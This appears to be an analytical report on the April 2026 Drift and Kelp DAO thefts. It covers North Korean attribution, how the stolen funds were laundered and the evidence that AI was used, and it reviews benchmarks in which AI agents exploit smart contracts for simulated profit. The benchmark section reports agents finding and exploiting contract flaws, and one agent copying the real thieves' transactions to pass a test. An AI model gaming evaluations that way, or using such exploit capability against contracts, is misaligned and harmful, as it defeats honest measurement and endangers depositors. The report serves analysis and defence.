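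When Drift made its April statement, Mandiant was still examining the affected devices and had not attributed the theft. In early June, Drift announced that Mandiant had "conclusively attributed" it to a North Korean group called UNC6862. Many accounts still name UNC4736, but they should now name UNC6862 instead. The link to Radiant may well still hold, since Drift describes UNC6862 as having "direct ties" to other state-sponsored hackers behind similar attacks, and Mandiant may later decide that two of its clusters are one team.

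Drift published only a short summary of Mandiant's work, which mentions data recovered during the review and methods that match earlier North Korean operations. Outsiders can check less of the evidence than they can in the Kelp case, where LayerZero published a long technical report. I still think it very likely that North Korea was behind the Drift theft.

### Why TraderTraitor probably did not rob Drift

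CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the security firm Blockaid linked both April thefts and a $32 million theft from Humanity Protocol to TraderTraitor. The Drift attribution is probably wrong, because Mandiant examined both April break-ins and filed them under different names. If Mandiant had recognised TraderTraitor at Drift, it would have used the label it already had for that group.

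TRM Labs also considers the Drift attackers a separate North Korean group, and tanuki42 and tayvano, who helped on both cases, seem to agree. They found that the Kelp attackers' transactions matched TraderTraitor's habits and differed from those of other North Korean groups.

The names add to the confusion because some people use "Lazarus Group" for all of North Korea's hackers and others for only some of them. Even TRM describes the Drift attackers as distinct from TraderTraitor in one passage and from Lazarus in another. A report that blames Lazarus for both thefts may therefore be correct in the broad sense, but readers can learn little from it about which hackers carried out each theft.

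### What governments have said

Neither the FBI nor the US Treasury appears to have publicly named a culprit for either April theft, so the public attributions come from private companies, several of which sell tracing or security services. The FBI named a culprit within days of the Bybit theft, and again for Binance in October, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). Its silence about the April thefts is not good evidence of doubt, because law enforcement had told Arbitrum's Security Council who the Kelp attackers were before the council froze their ether.

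The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Institutions Involved in Laundering Cybercrime Proceeds*, which predates the April thefts, lists eight people and two entities. United Nations investigators estimated that North Korea stole $3 billion in crypto between 2017 and 2023, according to The Record. The UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea lost its mandate in 2024, which may be why there is no comparable UN finding about Drift or Kelp.

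On 3 May, North Korea's Foreign Ministry called American accusations of hacking "absurd slander" and accused the US government, "reptile media organs and plot-breeding organizations" of inventing a threat, according to Anadolu's *North Korea rejects US cyber threat claims as 'absurd slander'* (2026). The Korea Herald's *North Korea rejects cybercrime allegations, accuses US of smear campaign* connects the statement with the Drift and Kelp thefts, but the passages it quotes mention neither. The ministry offered no alternative explanation for the funding traces. A government would deny such thefts whether or not it had ordered them, so the denial hardly changes the likelihood that North Korea was responsible.

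### Drift's proceeds: a quick exit, then a long wait

The Drift attackers moved quickly at first. They exchanged the stolen tokens for the stablecoin USDC through Jupiter, moved it from Solana to Ethereum and bought ether, mostly within hours. They had good reason to hurry, because Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze it but can't freeze ether. TRM Labs found that single transfers were often worth millions of dollars and that the attackers moved faster than the Bybit thieves had.

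The attackers then stopped moving the funds. In early May, 130,259 ether, worth about $293 million, was in four wallets, according to PYMNTS's *Drift Issues Bounty on $295 Million Stolen in DeFi Hack* (2026). Exchanges had flagged the wallets, so the attackers could not easily sell the ether on those exchanges. TRM expected the group to wait months or years, as it had after earlier thefts.

The wait lasted about three months. The attackers reportedly sent about $44 million through Tornado Cash in July and started again in October, according to CoinTurk's *Drift saldırısında çalınan 32 milyon dolarlık ETH yeniden taşındı* (2026), which relies on several blockchain trackers. One tracker put the October movement at 25,700 ether in a day, which the attackers deposited in lots of 100.

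CoinTurk estimates that they had between 82,000 and 94,000 ether left. A rough check supports this. At October's price of about $2,390, July's $44 million would be some 18,400 ether, which leaves

$$130{,}259 - 18{,}400 - 25{,}700 \approx 86{,}000.$$

If the attackers still have the 86,000 ether, their holding has fallen in value from about $193 million in early May to about $136 million in early December.

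### Kelp's proceeds: ether into bitcoin

The Kelp attackers had already turned most of their rsETH into ether by borrowing from Aave and other lenders. They then left 30,766 ether on Arbitrum, a decision TRM Labs calls almost inexplicable, and the network's council froze it. In what TRM describes as a "mad laundering scramble", the attackers had exchanged about $175 million in ether for bitcoin by the end of April, mostly through THORChain. They also used Umbra, a privacy tool on Ethereum, to hide some of the links between their wallets.

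THORChain lets people trade a coin on one blockchain for a coin on another without opening an account or proving who they are. A customer sends ether to an address that the network's operators control jointly, and the network pays out bitcoin from its own pools, so the customer holds no bridge token that an issuer could freeze. Both ledgers are public, so investigators can still see both halves of the trade, but they have to match them and then trace the money from there on the Bitcoin blockchain.

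THORChain's developers say that nobody runs the service centrally and that it cannot reject transactions. TRM doubts this, citing statements by people in the project. The FBI evidently thinks the operators can do something, because after the Binance theft it asked them by name to block the thieves' addresses, according to ETV Bharat's *FBI Blames North Korea For $6.3 Billion Binance Crypto Hack* (2026).

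The Bybit thieves had used the same route. Most of their ether went through THORChain between 24 February and 2 March 2025, and within a month of the theft they had converted 86.29% of it to bitcoin, according to CertiK (2026), a blockchain security company. TRM treats the similarity as evidence that TraderTraitor robbed Kelp. It is weaker evidence than the funding traces, because any thief who had just lost 30,766 ether to a freeze would have hurried, and THORChain was an obvious choice when few other large services would take the money.

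TRM adds that Chinese intermediaries, not the North Koreans, handle almost all of this later stage. Investigators tracing the bitcoin may therefore be seeing the intermediaries' transactions, which makes it harder to tell how much money reaches Pyongyang.

The Kelp DAO attackers must have kept well below the headline figure of $292 million. They borrowed about $236 million, leaving their rsETH behind as collateral, and then lost roughly $71 million of the borrowed funds to Arbitrum's freeze. The $175 million that went to bitcoin is slightly more than the remaining $165 million or so, perhaps because TRM used different prices. By either figure, they seem to have kept about 60% of the headline amount, before paying the brokers.

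### How much of all stolen cryptocurrency North Korea takes

TRM Labs' finding that North Korea took 76% of the money in 3% of the incidents follows almost entirely from the size of these two thefts. If two incidents are 3% of the total, there were about 67 through April. If $577 million is 76% of the losses, all hackers together took about $759 million. The other 65 or so incidents therefore cost

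$$\frac{\$759 \text{ million} - \$577 \text{ million}}{65} \approx \$2.8 \text{ million}$$

each on average, about a hundredth of what Drift or Kelp lost.

TRM updated its figures on 30 October, the day after the Binance theft, in TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026). Its two reports give this history:

| Period | North Korea's share of crypto hack losses |
|---|---|
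| 2020 | 7% |
| 2021 | Under 10% |
| 2022 | 22% |
| 2023 | 37% |
| 2024 | 39% |
| 2025 | 64% |
| 2026, through April | 76% |
| 2026, through late October | 85% |

The share has risen every year since 2021, but one theft can move it a long way. Bybit accounts for most of the jump in 2025, and Binance for the latest one. TRM now attributes $7.4 billion in 2026 losses to North Korea, which at 85% implies about $8.7 billion for all hackers. Without the $6.36 billion from Binance, North Korea's share would be

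$$\frac{7.4 - 6.36}{8.7 - 6.36} \approx 44\%.$$

So North Korea's share was probably falling between April and the Binance theft. Blockaid's figures for the first half of the year show the same decline. Blockaid attributes about 55% of $1.1 billion to North Korea, even though it counts the Humanity Protocol theft as North Korean too.

Other companies' estimates for 2026 are close to TRM's. Elliptic estimates $7.6 billion, and Chainalysis puts North Korea's share at 89%, according to HeadTopics' *North Korea Dismisses US Claims Over $6 Billion Binance Crypto Heist*. The estimates are close mainly because all three companies blame North Korea for the Binance theft, which makes up most of the total.

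TRM's and CertiK's long-run figures differ more. TRM's total since 2017 is $12.8 billion, including $7.4 billion from 2026, which leaves about $5.4 billion for the nine years before. CertiK's total for 2016 to early 2026 is $6.75 billion, a quarter more than that $5.4 billion. The number of attacks differs even more, with TRM counting 100 incidents through October 2026 and CertiK counting 263 by early that year.

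Investigators put most of their effort into the largest thefts, and a small theft that nobody attributes to North Korea is left out of its total. This matters for TRM's argument that North Korea carries out a few precise operations and is not attacking more often. According to Help Net Security, Elliptic linked more than thirty hacks besides Bybit to North Korea in 2025. North Korea's hackers may be choosing their targets more carefully, as TRM believes, or they may be attacking constantly and attracting notice mainly when they steal a large amount.

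## The claim that the attackers used AI

The evidence that North Korean hackers used artificial intelligence in these thefts is much weaker than the evidence that they committed them. It is mostly an inference by TRM Labs and some other experts, who thought the attacks were too sophisticated for North Korea to have planned without AI. Nobody appears to have published a prompt, an account record or a piece of AI-generated code from either theft. Many North Korean hackers were using chatbots and AI coding tools by early 2026, so someone on these teams quite possibly did too. The claim that AI chose Drift and Kelp as targets or worked out how to rob them has much less support.

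### From "begun to speculate" to "AI gave"

At the end of April, TRM Labs wrote that its analysts had "begun to speculate" that North Korean operators were using AI to study targets and deceive their staff. It thought this would fit the growing precision of attacks like the one on Drift. It did not mention AI in connection with Kelp.

On 15 May Bloomberg reported a much stronger claim from TRM, that the hackers in both thefts appeared to have used AI to choose their targets and design their exploits. Nick Carlsen, the TRM investigator and a former FBI analyst, said, "I highly suspect that North Koreans used AI to engineer both." He added that this was "all stuff North Korea never used to do".

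In about two weeks, TRM went from speculation to strong suspicion and extended the claim to Kelp. It also gave AI a bigger role, in designing the attacks. Bloomberg's article does not mention any discovery that would explain the change. When Carlsen spoke, LayerZero had not yet disclosed that the Kelp theft began with somebody tricking a developer, which North Korea had done many times before. TRM may have had private information that it has not published.

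Bloomberg kept most of the hedges in its text but not in its headlines. The same article also ran under the headline *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026). The Next Web then published *AI gave North Korean hackers a $600 million month* (2026), although its text says only that experts "believe" the attackers used AI.

The strongest version of the claim appears in an incident database run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) states as fact that North Korean groups used AI for social engineering, deepfakes and automated scanning, and that this led to the breaches at Kelp, Drift and the wallet company Zerion. An AI system wrote the summary, and a disclaimer on the page says it does not represent the OECD's official views. The entry says that criminals were selling deepfake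 tools, but this is not evidence that anyone used one against Drift or Kelp. A researcher who counts AI incidents from this database would still count both thefts as confirmed cases.

The pattern repeated in November, after the Binance theft. EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) opens by saying only that AI "may be helping" the hackers. The underlying Bloomberg report, which The Straits Times published as *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* (2026), quotes Carlsen as saying that TraderTraitor's new techniques suggest "ample use of AI", but also that the group's "bread and butter is the human part".

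### The inference from sophistication

More than half a dozen security researchers told Bloomberg that working out whether hackers used AI is not an exact science. They look at how sophisticated an attack was, what methods it used and how hard the target seems to have been to find. The argument that AI probably made the difference in the April thefts is roughly that the attacks were far more sophisticated than North Korea's earlier ones and used methods new to it, that AI tools that could supply the missing skills had recently become widely available, and that the number of DeFi hacks jumped in the same month.

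This is a reasonable basis for suspicion. Carlsen specialises in North Korean crypto crime, so his sense of what is unusual for these groups deserves some weight. The inference also has a precedent. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI as Tradecraft* (2026), recorded before the thefts, a Microsoft analyst described a similar change in another North Korean group, Coral Sleet, which had sped up sharply over about six months and begun trying things it had never tried. Microsoft attributed the change to the group's use of AI at every step.

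How far the argument should move anyone depends on how hard these thefts would have been without AI. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is an even chance that a North Korean team used AI to plan a given theft. If a team with AI is $r$ times as likely to pull off such a theft as a team without it, then after seeing the theft the investigator should put the chance at

$$\frac{r}{r+1}.$$

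If $r$ is 3, the chance rises from 50% to 75%. If $r$ is 1.2, because a patient, well-funded team could have done nearly as well without AI, the chance rises only to about 55%. Nobody can measure $r$, but the details of the two thefts suggest that it is closer to 1.2.

### How new the methods were

Much of what happened in April had happened before. In May 2024, TraderTraitor stole about $308 million from DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange. The Free Press Journal's *Who is TraderTraitor, The North Korean Hacking Unit* explains that an attacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn approached an employee of Ginco, a wallet company. The employee ran code that installed malware, which gave the group access to DMM's systems.

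The Kelp theft followed the same pattern. A supplier's employee ran malicious code, and the attackers used the supplier to reach its customer. The pretext may also have been similar. According to LayerZero Labs' report, the company's developer downloaded a repository with "candidate" in its name, which suggests a fake job test.

TRM Labs contrasted the Drift attack with North Korea's "traditional emphasis on simple private key compromises". But North Korea had already moved beyond stealing keys in the Bybit theft, more than a year earlier. The Hacker News also says UNC4736, the group that Drift first suspected, carried out the X_TRADER/3CX breach of 2023, which spread malicious code to users through the two programs it is named after.

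The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) describes the Drift theft less dramatically than TRM did, calling it a familiar North Korean playbook "with an in-person twist". The firm says the attackers used false identities and patiently built relationships to reach people with privileged access, much as North Korea's fake remote workers do.

TRM itself wrote that the in-person meetings "may be unprecedented" in North Korea's crypto thefts. But AI explains the meetings less than any other part of the operation, because a chatbot cannot attend a conference. Someone had to recruit intermediaries, pay for their travel to several countries over six months, and put more than $1 million into a vault on Drift. That suggests a bigger budget and more people, and North Korea had both after the Bybit theft.

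AI could still have helped the false trading firm produce convincing professional histories, a written strategy and informed questions about how the exchange worked. According to the Microsoft analysts, North Korea's fake remote workers already use language models for similar tasks, such as writing résumés and filling in LinkedIn pages. So TRM's April suggestion, that AI helped with reconnaissance and social engineering, is plausible for Drift. The May version, in which AI designed the exploits, needs separate evidence.

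### Whether the targets were hard to find

Neither weakness was obscure enough to suggest that the attackers used AI. OtterSec had publicly warned about the lasting signatures that Drift's attackers used, and anyone could see on Ethereum that Kelp had a single verifier. Without AI, a competent programmer could have listed the bridges with one verifier and sorted them by how much money they held, though an AI tool would have made that quicker.

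The timing at Drift also counts against the idea that AI picked the target by finding its weak point. Drift moved to its much-criticised council setup only on 27 March, about six months after the fake trading firm first approached its staff. No tool could have found that setup in autumn 2025, though it might have flagged Drift for another reason, such as the amount of money on deposit.

The Kelp attackers were also careless at times. They lost about $71 million because they left ether on Arbitrum, where the network's council could take it. This mistake does not rule out AI assistance, since the attackers could have ignored good advice or received bad advice from an AI system. But investigators who count the skillful parts of an operation as evidence of AI use should also count mistakes like this one as evidence against it.

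### What the forensic report on Kelp contains

The best candidate for AI-assisted work in either theft is probably the program the attackers inserted into LayerZero's servers to deceive the verifier. Someone had to write it for this purpose, although Mandiant found that it used a freely available library to intercept data.

LayerZero's report describes the recovered parts of this program in detail and never mentions AI. That counts only slightly against the claim, because the investigators were explaining what the code did and who had sent it, not how it was written.

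The code would also have been difficult to judge. AI systems tend to write a lot of comments, which are notes that programmers leave in source code, but turning source code into a finished program normally strips them out. Mandiant had only parts of the finished program to examine, and an AI system could have written every line without leaving an obvious trace in them.

### The rise in hacks during April

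Bloomberg reported that the number of DeFi exploits reached a record in April, almost twice the March figure. The researchers it interviewed considered the rise itself a clear sign that hackers were using AI. The Next Web puts the number at 28 to 30, but says this was almost double the previous high, not the March figure.

Even if AI caused the rise in exploits, that would be little evidence that North Korea used it. Most of the exploits were small, and Bloomberg's experts attributed them to hackers getting better at scanning software for weaknesses. Drift and Kelp did not lose their money through faults in their contracts' code, so tests of how well AI agents find such faults are not directly relevant to the two thefts.

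TRM's view that North Korea is not attacking more often also sets North Korea apart from the trend. By contrast, Coral Sleet's attacks grew in both number and variety when it took up AI. TRM could reply that an elite team would use AI to improve a few large operations instead of carrying out more small ones. That may be right, but then the rise in small hacks is no longer evidence about what the elite team did.

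Bloomberg also reported that there was no evidence the hackers had access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic was withholding because of its hacking abilities. If the attackers used AI, they probably used a tool that was publicly available at the time.

### What direct evidence looks like

Investigators have found much better evidence of AI use in other North Korean operations. The clearest case became public four days after the Kelp theft. In *Inside Lazarus*, a report for the security firm Expel, Hutchins (2026) describes a group he calls HexagonalRodent, which offers programmers fake jobs and sends them test assignments containing malware. The group accidentally exposed some of the prompts it had used to write two new hacking tools with AI. The tools' code was still readable and full of emojis, which are rare in code written by people but common in code written by some AI systems.

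Hutchins could also check with the companies whose products the hackers had used. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, blocked the user. OpenAI confirmed that a small number of accounts linked to the group had been used to ask ChatGPT for help with topics such as password recovery, but said this use was limited and gave the hackers no new capabilities. Hutchins called the group's use of AI heavy. Both descriptions may be accurate, because each company can see only the activity on its own service.

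A captured or infected computer can provide similar evidence. Somebody else's malware had infected a computer used by a North Korean operator, and the security company Flashpoint examined logs from it. Flashpoint found frequent visits to ChatGPT and the writing tool Quillbot, which the operator probably used to get around the language barrier.

Google (2025) reported that state-backed hackers, including North Korea's, were misusing its Gemini model at every stage of their operations, and a later Google report quotes a prompt that another hacking group gave Gemini. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that attackers had manipulated its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations. Hutchins says Anthropic also caught several North Korean hackers opening accounts in 2025 and banned them before they could send any prompts.

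None of these companies appears to have published anything comparable about Drift or Kelp. Google's silence is the most interesting because it runs Gemini and owns Mandiant, which investigated both thefts, so it could in principle compare Mandiant's findings from the victims' machines with Gemini users' requests. Google may have looked and found nothing, or found something and kept it private, or the attackers may have used another company's model.

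They may also have run a model on their own computers. Many capable models are free to download, and no company keeps a record of what a user types into one. Carlsen is particularly worried about Chinese models of this kind, according to HeadTopics' *트랙커트레이터 해킹과 TRM랩스의 AI 분석, 북한 가상자산 범죄 실태*, which summarises an interview he gave to a South Korean newspaper in November. Proof might therefore have to come from the attackers' own devices, which are presumably in North Korea or China. The lack of direct evidence is a good reason not to report the attackers' use of AI as a fact, though it only weakly suggests that they didn't use it.

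HexagonalRodent also raises a problem for the argument from sophistication. Hutchins describes the group as opportunistic and fairly unsophisticated, unlike TraderTraitor, which carefully targets and breaks into large crypto companies. Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026) reports that HexagonalRodent's malware collected data from 26,584 wallets on 2,726 programmers' computers in the first three months of 2026. Those wallets held at most $12 million, or about $450 each, and the group may not have been able to empty all of them. So the North Korean group with the best-documented use of AI was stealing modest sums from many people. That AI helped weak hackers reach more victims does not show that it helped skilled hackers plan a $292 million theft.

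### Zerion, the victim that did blame AI

Zerion lost about $100,000 in a theft in April, but its customers lost nothing. Its report, quoted by AMBCrypto (2026), attributes the theft to an "AI-enabled social engineering attack linked to a DPRK [North Korean] threat actor". The attacker obtained an employee's logged-in sessions and credentials, and the keys to wallets the company used for testing and other internal purposes.

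Zerion called the attack on it "AI-enabled", but neither Drift nor LayerZero has said anything similar about its own case. As a victim, Zerion could examine the messages its staff received and the devices they used, so it was better placed to judge than a company tracing the money from outside. Still, the phrase "AI-enabled" does not explain how Zerion recognised the AI or what the AI did. It could cover anything from a faked video call to an email polished by a chatbot.

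AMBCrypto connects the theft with similar attacks that the Security Alliance, a group of crypto security specialists, was investigating. Between 6 February and 7 April, the alliance identified 164 malicious websites, nearly three a day, linked to a North Korean group called UNC1069. AI makes it much easier to produce plausible websites in such numbers. But Mandiant uses different labels for the Kelp and Drift attackers, so even solid proof that UNC1069 used AI would not show whether they did too.

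The Zerion case seems to have led people to apply the AI label to Drift before TRM had said anything. TodayOnChain's *North Korea Used AI to Hack Zerion in Second Crypto Attack*, which summarizes an article by the news site Cointelegraph, calls the Zerion hack the month's second AI-enabled social engineering attack linked to North Korea, after the one on Drift. Drift's own account of the false trading firm had described meetings, Telegram chats and suspicious software, but not AI. Since North Koreans had used social engineering against both companies that month and Zerion had mentioned AI, a reader in mid-April could easily have concluded that Drift had too.

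### Doubts before the thefts, and reports since

No named investigator seems to have publicly disputed Carlsen's claim. The closest thing to a dissenting view predates the thefts. In the Microsoft podcast of 11 March, Greg Schlomer, who tracks North Korean hackers for Microsoft, said the first groups to adopt AI were Coral Sleet and the huge, loosely organised operation that places fake remote workers. He thought that Jade Sleet (Microsoft's name for TraderTraitor) and Citrine Sleet (its name for the group Drift first suspected) were more bureaucratic and probably could not experiment as freely. Asked whether North Korean hackers were using AI to look for software flaws, Schlomer said he did not think Microsoft had seen that specifically.

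This was an educated guess about how these organisations work, and Schlomer expected the situation to change within months, which it did. According to Infobae, Microsoft listed Jade Sleet in late October among three North Korean groups that had built AI into all of their operations. Microsoft's main example for Jade Sleet was three fake companies that the group used to approach possible victims between 8 and 12 June, seven weeks after the Kelp theft.

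TraderTraitor therefore seems to have taken up AI in earnest at some point in the first half of 2026. The Kelp theft falls in the middle of that period, so the group is more likely to have used AI for something in April than Schlomer's remarks alone would suggest. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) suggests what that use might have been. It reports that North Korean groups were using AI to write malware and manage the servers behind their attacks, and that some had tried letting AI agents carry out several steps by themselves.

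However, Microsoft's reports do not support the idea that AI does the planning. In March, Microsoft (2026) wrote that hackers who used AI in these ways still chose their own targets and timing. In October, it called AI a "force multiplier" for North Korea's hackers and said that people were still directing their operations, according to OKdiario's *Microsoft destapa cómo usan la IA los hackers de Corea del Norte* (2026).

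TRM sells tracing and monitoring tools to companies that fear such thefts, and its April report advertised several of them.

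## What AI systems can do against smart contracts, and April's smaller exploits

Bloomberg's May article on AI and crypto theft cites two tests in which AI agents attacked copies of real smart contracts. Those tests and several newer ones leave little doubt that agents can find and exploit flaws in contract code, sometimes without human help. But neither Drift nor Kelp lost its money through such a flaw, so the tests are weak evidence about the two large thefts. They are more relevant to April's other 26 DeFi exploits. AI probably helped with some of those, though the public evidence is circumstantial.

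### Anthropic's simulated thefts

In December 2025 Anthropic published a study by Xiao, Killian and colleagues of 405 smart contracts that thieves had stolen from between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the researchers gave an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and respond to the results, the contract's source code, a private copy of the blockchain from before the theft, and a million coins of the blockchain's own currency. The agent had one hour to find a flaw and write a program that made a profit of at least 0.1 coins.

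Given up to eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51%. DL News later misreported this figure as 63%. Some of these successes may reflect memory, because the models' training data included writing about crypto hacks. The researchers therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, or 56%.

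This is the basis for the overly broad claim, which Bloomberg repeated, that AI could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits by itself. All 34 cases came from one public catalogue of contract hacks, and the researchers excluded thefts that relied on social engineering or stolen keys, because their agents could not attempt them. That rule excluded the year's largest theft, from Bybit, and would also have excluded Drift and very probably Kelp.

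The 19 exploits earned $4.6 million in simulated money, up from about $5,000 for the models of a year earlier. That is almost ten doublings in a year:

$$\frac{12 \text{ months}}{\log_2(4{,}600{,}000 / 5{,}000)} \approx 1.2 \text{ months each},$$

close to the 1.3 months that Xiao and colleagues calculated and Bloomberg quoted. But two of the 19 flaws supplied 92% of the money. Opus 4.5 made about $3.5 million of its $3.7 million from one token, called FPC. GPT-5 exploited the same token and made only $1.12 million, because Opus went on to drain more of the pools that shared the flaw. A model that missed this one flaw would have seemed far behind on revenue even if it had solved everything else. The rise in the success rate, from 2% to 56%, is better evidence of real progress.

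The researchers also tested whether an attacker could make money without knowing in advance which contracts were faulty. They ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, so the profit was $218. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real thief used it to take about $1,000.

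### The a16z experiment

In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, published on 28 April, Park and Gleason of the venture capital firm a16z asked how far a non-expert could get with an ordinary coding agent. They tested OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 on 20 past Ethereum thefts in which the attacker had manipulated a price. In a typical case, the attacker takes out a huge loan that lasts for a single transaction, uses it to distort a price that a contract relies on, and profits before repaying the loan.

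At first, the agent produced a profitable attack in 10 of the 20 cases, but Park and Gleason discovered that it had been looking up the real thieves' transactions and copying them. After they blocked its access to that information, it succeeded in only two. They then gave it written guidance drawn from the same 20 thefts, which partly gave away the answers, and it succeeded in 14.

In every failed case, the agent had correctly identified the flaw. It often gave up because it calculated that an attack would be unprofitable, even when the real thief had made more than $1 million. When the researchers lowered the minimum profit it had to make from $10,000 to $100, it kept trying longer and succeeded more often. So some of the failures came from bad profit estimates, which a person with experience of such attacks could have corrected.

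Bloomberg wrote that the agent "always found the vulnerability" but could not fully design a profitable exploit. The claim about exploits is too pessimistic, since the agent succeeded 14 times with guidance. The agent also had help finding the vulnerability, because the researchers had told it which contract to examine and that the flaw involved price manipulation, whereas a thief starts with thousands of contracts, most of which have no profitable flaw.

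The Drift theft also involved a false price, but it differed from the attacks in this experiment because Drift's attackers already controlled the exchange when they set the price.

### Later results

Other tests in the first half of 2026 gave very different scores. OpenAI released EVMbench in February with the investment firm Paradigm and OtterSec, the security company that had warned about durable nonces. A month later, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) challenged its results. In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated Anthropic's test with Mythos Preview, the model the company was withholding. The largest test, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), was published in June.

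| Test | What the agents attacked | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, February | Flaws from past audits | 72.2% exploited |
| Peng and colleagues, March | 22 thefts since mid-February | None exploited |
| Park and Gleason, April | 20 price manipulations | 10% alone, 70% with guidance |
| Cheng and colleagues, May | 12 thefts since January | All exploited |
| Huang and colleagues, June | 200 past thefts | 43.7% of the real thieves' profit, on average |

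Differences in how the tests were designed explain much of the gap in results. EVMbench's flaws came from auditing contests, most of which had ended before August 2025, so they may have been in the models' training data. The agents also attacked fresh copies of the contracts on an empty test blockchain. Peng and colleagues used thefts too recent to be in any model's training data, and their agents had to collect the state of the blockchain, obtain tokens and make a profit without hints. The best agent recognised 65% of the flaws, but all 110 attempts to exploit them failed.

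Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in Cheng and colleagues' test, given eight attempts at each, and took $35 million in simulated money. The next-best Anthropic model took about $20 million. The earlier failures had seemed to support Park and Gleason's conclusion that agents could find flaws but not reliably profit from them, but that conclusion no longer holds for at least some contracts. The test results came out a week after Bloomberg's article, in which Anthropic declined to say whether it had repeated the experiment with Mythos.

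Cheng and colleagues put the latest doubling time for simulated revenue at 0.7 months. They put the earlier doubling time at 1.1 months, compared with 1.3 in the original study. With only 12 contracts, these figures depend heavily on whether a model solves one or two valuable cases.

Huang and colleagues told their agents where each flaw was and what type it was, so GPT-5.5's score of 43.7%, at $2.39 per case, measures only the ability to exploit a known flaw. In a separate task, the best agent identified 37.5% of flaws from scratch. On thefts from 2025 onward, which the models were less likely to have read about, scores for finding flaws fell by 12 to 16 points, but scores for exploiting them fell by only 2 to 6. Memory of past thefts may therefore inflate scores for finding flaws more than scores for exploiting them.

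The newest test, from 27 November, measures only how many flaws agents find. In *AI Smart Contract Audit*, Mansouri describes how the auditing company Dedaub ran agents on eight projects its staff had already audited. Six were in Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, and the auditors had found 22 serious bugs in them. A typical agent found 23% of these bugs in June and 45% in the autumn, when Dedaub was using models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. All the agents together found 73%. With only 22 bugs, each one changes the score by 4.5 percentage points, and Dedaub ran each agent only once.

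Across all eight projects, the agents also found 16 serious bugs that the auditors had missed. A score of 45% is poor for an auditor, who is supposed to find every serious bug in one project, but it is alarming because a thief needs only one bug in any project. A single prompt to a leading model cost just $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code.

### The other 26 exploits of April

DefiLlama counted 28 exploits in April, with losses of $635.2 million, according to yyctrader (2026), in *DeFi Sets New Hack Record as April Logs 28 Exploits*. The previous record was 15, set in March. Some reports compare April with the month before and others with the old record, but the number is the same. Drift and Kelp accounted for 91% of the money, which leaves

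$$\frac{\$635.2 \text{ million} - \$578 \text{ million}}{26} \approx \$2.2 \text{ million}$$

for each of the others on average. Even that average is high for most of them, because four thefts account for about three quarters of the remainder:

- Rhea Lend lost $18.4 million to an attacker who used fake collateral.
- Grinex, a Russia-linked exchange under sanctions, lost $15 million from a wallet connected to the internet.
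- Wasabi Perps lost $5.5 million through a compromised administrator's key.
- The Sweat Foundation lost $3.5 million from a contract on the NEAR blockchain.

The other 22 lost less than $15 million between them, or about $670,000 each.

A program that scans contract code would not have helped anyone steal the keys to Grinex or Wasabi. CertiK's figures for April, which appear in CryptoPotato's *KelpDAO and Drift Lead Devastating $650M Crypto Hack Wave of April* (2026), allow a rough split by cause. Only its category for compromised wallets is large enough to contain Drift and Kelp, so the last column subtracts them from that row:

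| Cause | Losses in April | Without Drift and Kelp |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised wallets | $611 million | $33.8 million |
| Price manipulation | $18.8 million | $18.8 million |
| Flaws in code | $16.9 million | $16.9 million |
| Phishing | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Attacks on websites | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |

Price manipulation and flawed code, the two causes the AI tests cover, make up about half of the remaining $73.5 million. Rhea probably accounts for almost all of the price manipulation. Their share of incidents could be higher, since the smallest thefts may mostly have exploited flawed code.

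The categories are not very reliable. CertiK's later report puts losses from compromised wallets at a little over $444 million for the first half of the year. That is less than Drift and Kelp lost together, although the report names the two thefts as the main causes of those losses.

### Whether AI scanning explains the rise

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the number of hacks in April. If hacks happened independently at March's record rate of 15 a month, a month with 28 or more would occur about once in 600 months. Real hacks cluster more than this assumes, because thieves can exploit the same flaw in every project that copied the code. Still, a jump this large in DefiLlama's own count suggests that something had changed.

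AI fits the timing well. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) describes a surge of reports to bug bounty platforms. Several platforms date the turning point to February, when more capable models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came out. By the third quarter, the crypto platform HackenProof was receiving about 6,100 reports a month, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025. Many were duplicates or wrong, but researchers were also finding more real flaws. Thieves could buy access to the same models, and DefiLlama's count reached its first record the month after the models came out.

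AI also changes which contracts are worth attacking. An attacker who scans contracts at random makes a profit if the average haul is larger than the cost of a scan divided by the chance of finding a flaw. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, a scan cost $1.22 and two contracts in 2,849 had a usable flaw, so the break-even haul was

$$\frac{\$1.22}{2/2{,}849} \approx \$1{,}740.$$

The median theft in Huang and colleagues' collection earned $49,000. Contracts holding that much money presumably attract more scrutiny, so an attacker would find fewer flaws per scan. But the calculation still supports the argument in DL News that hackers now search old contracts once too small to bother with.

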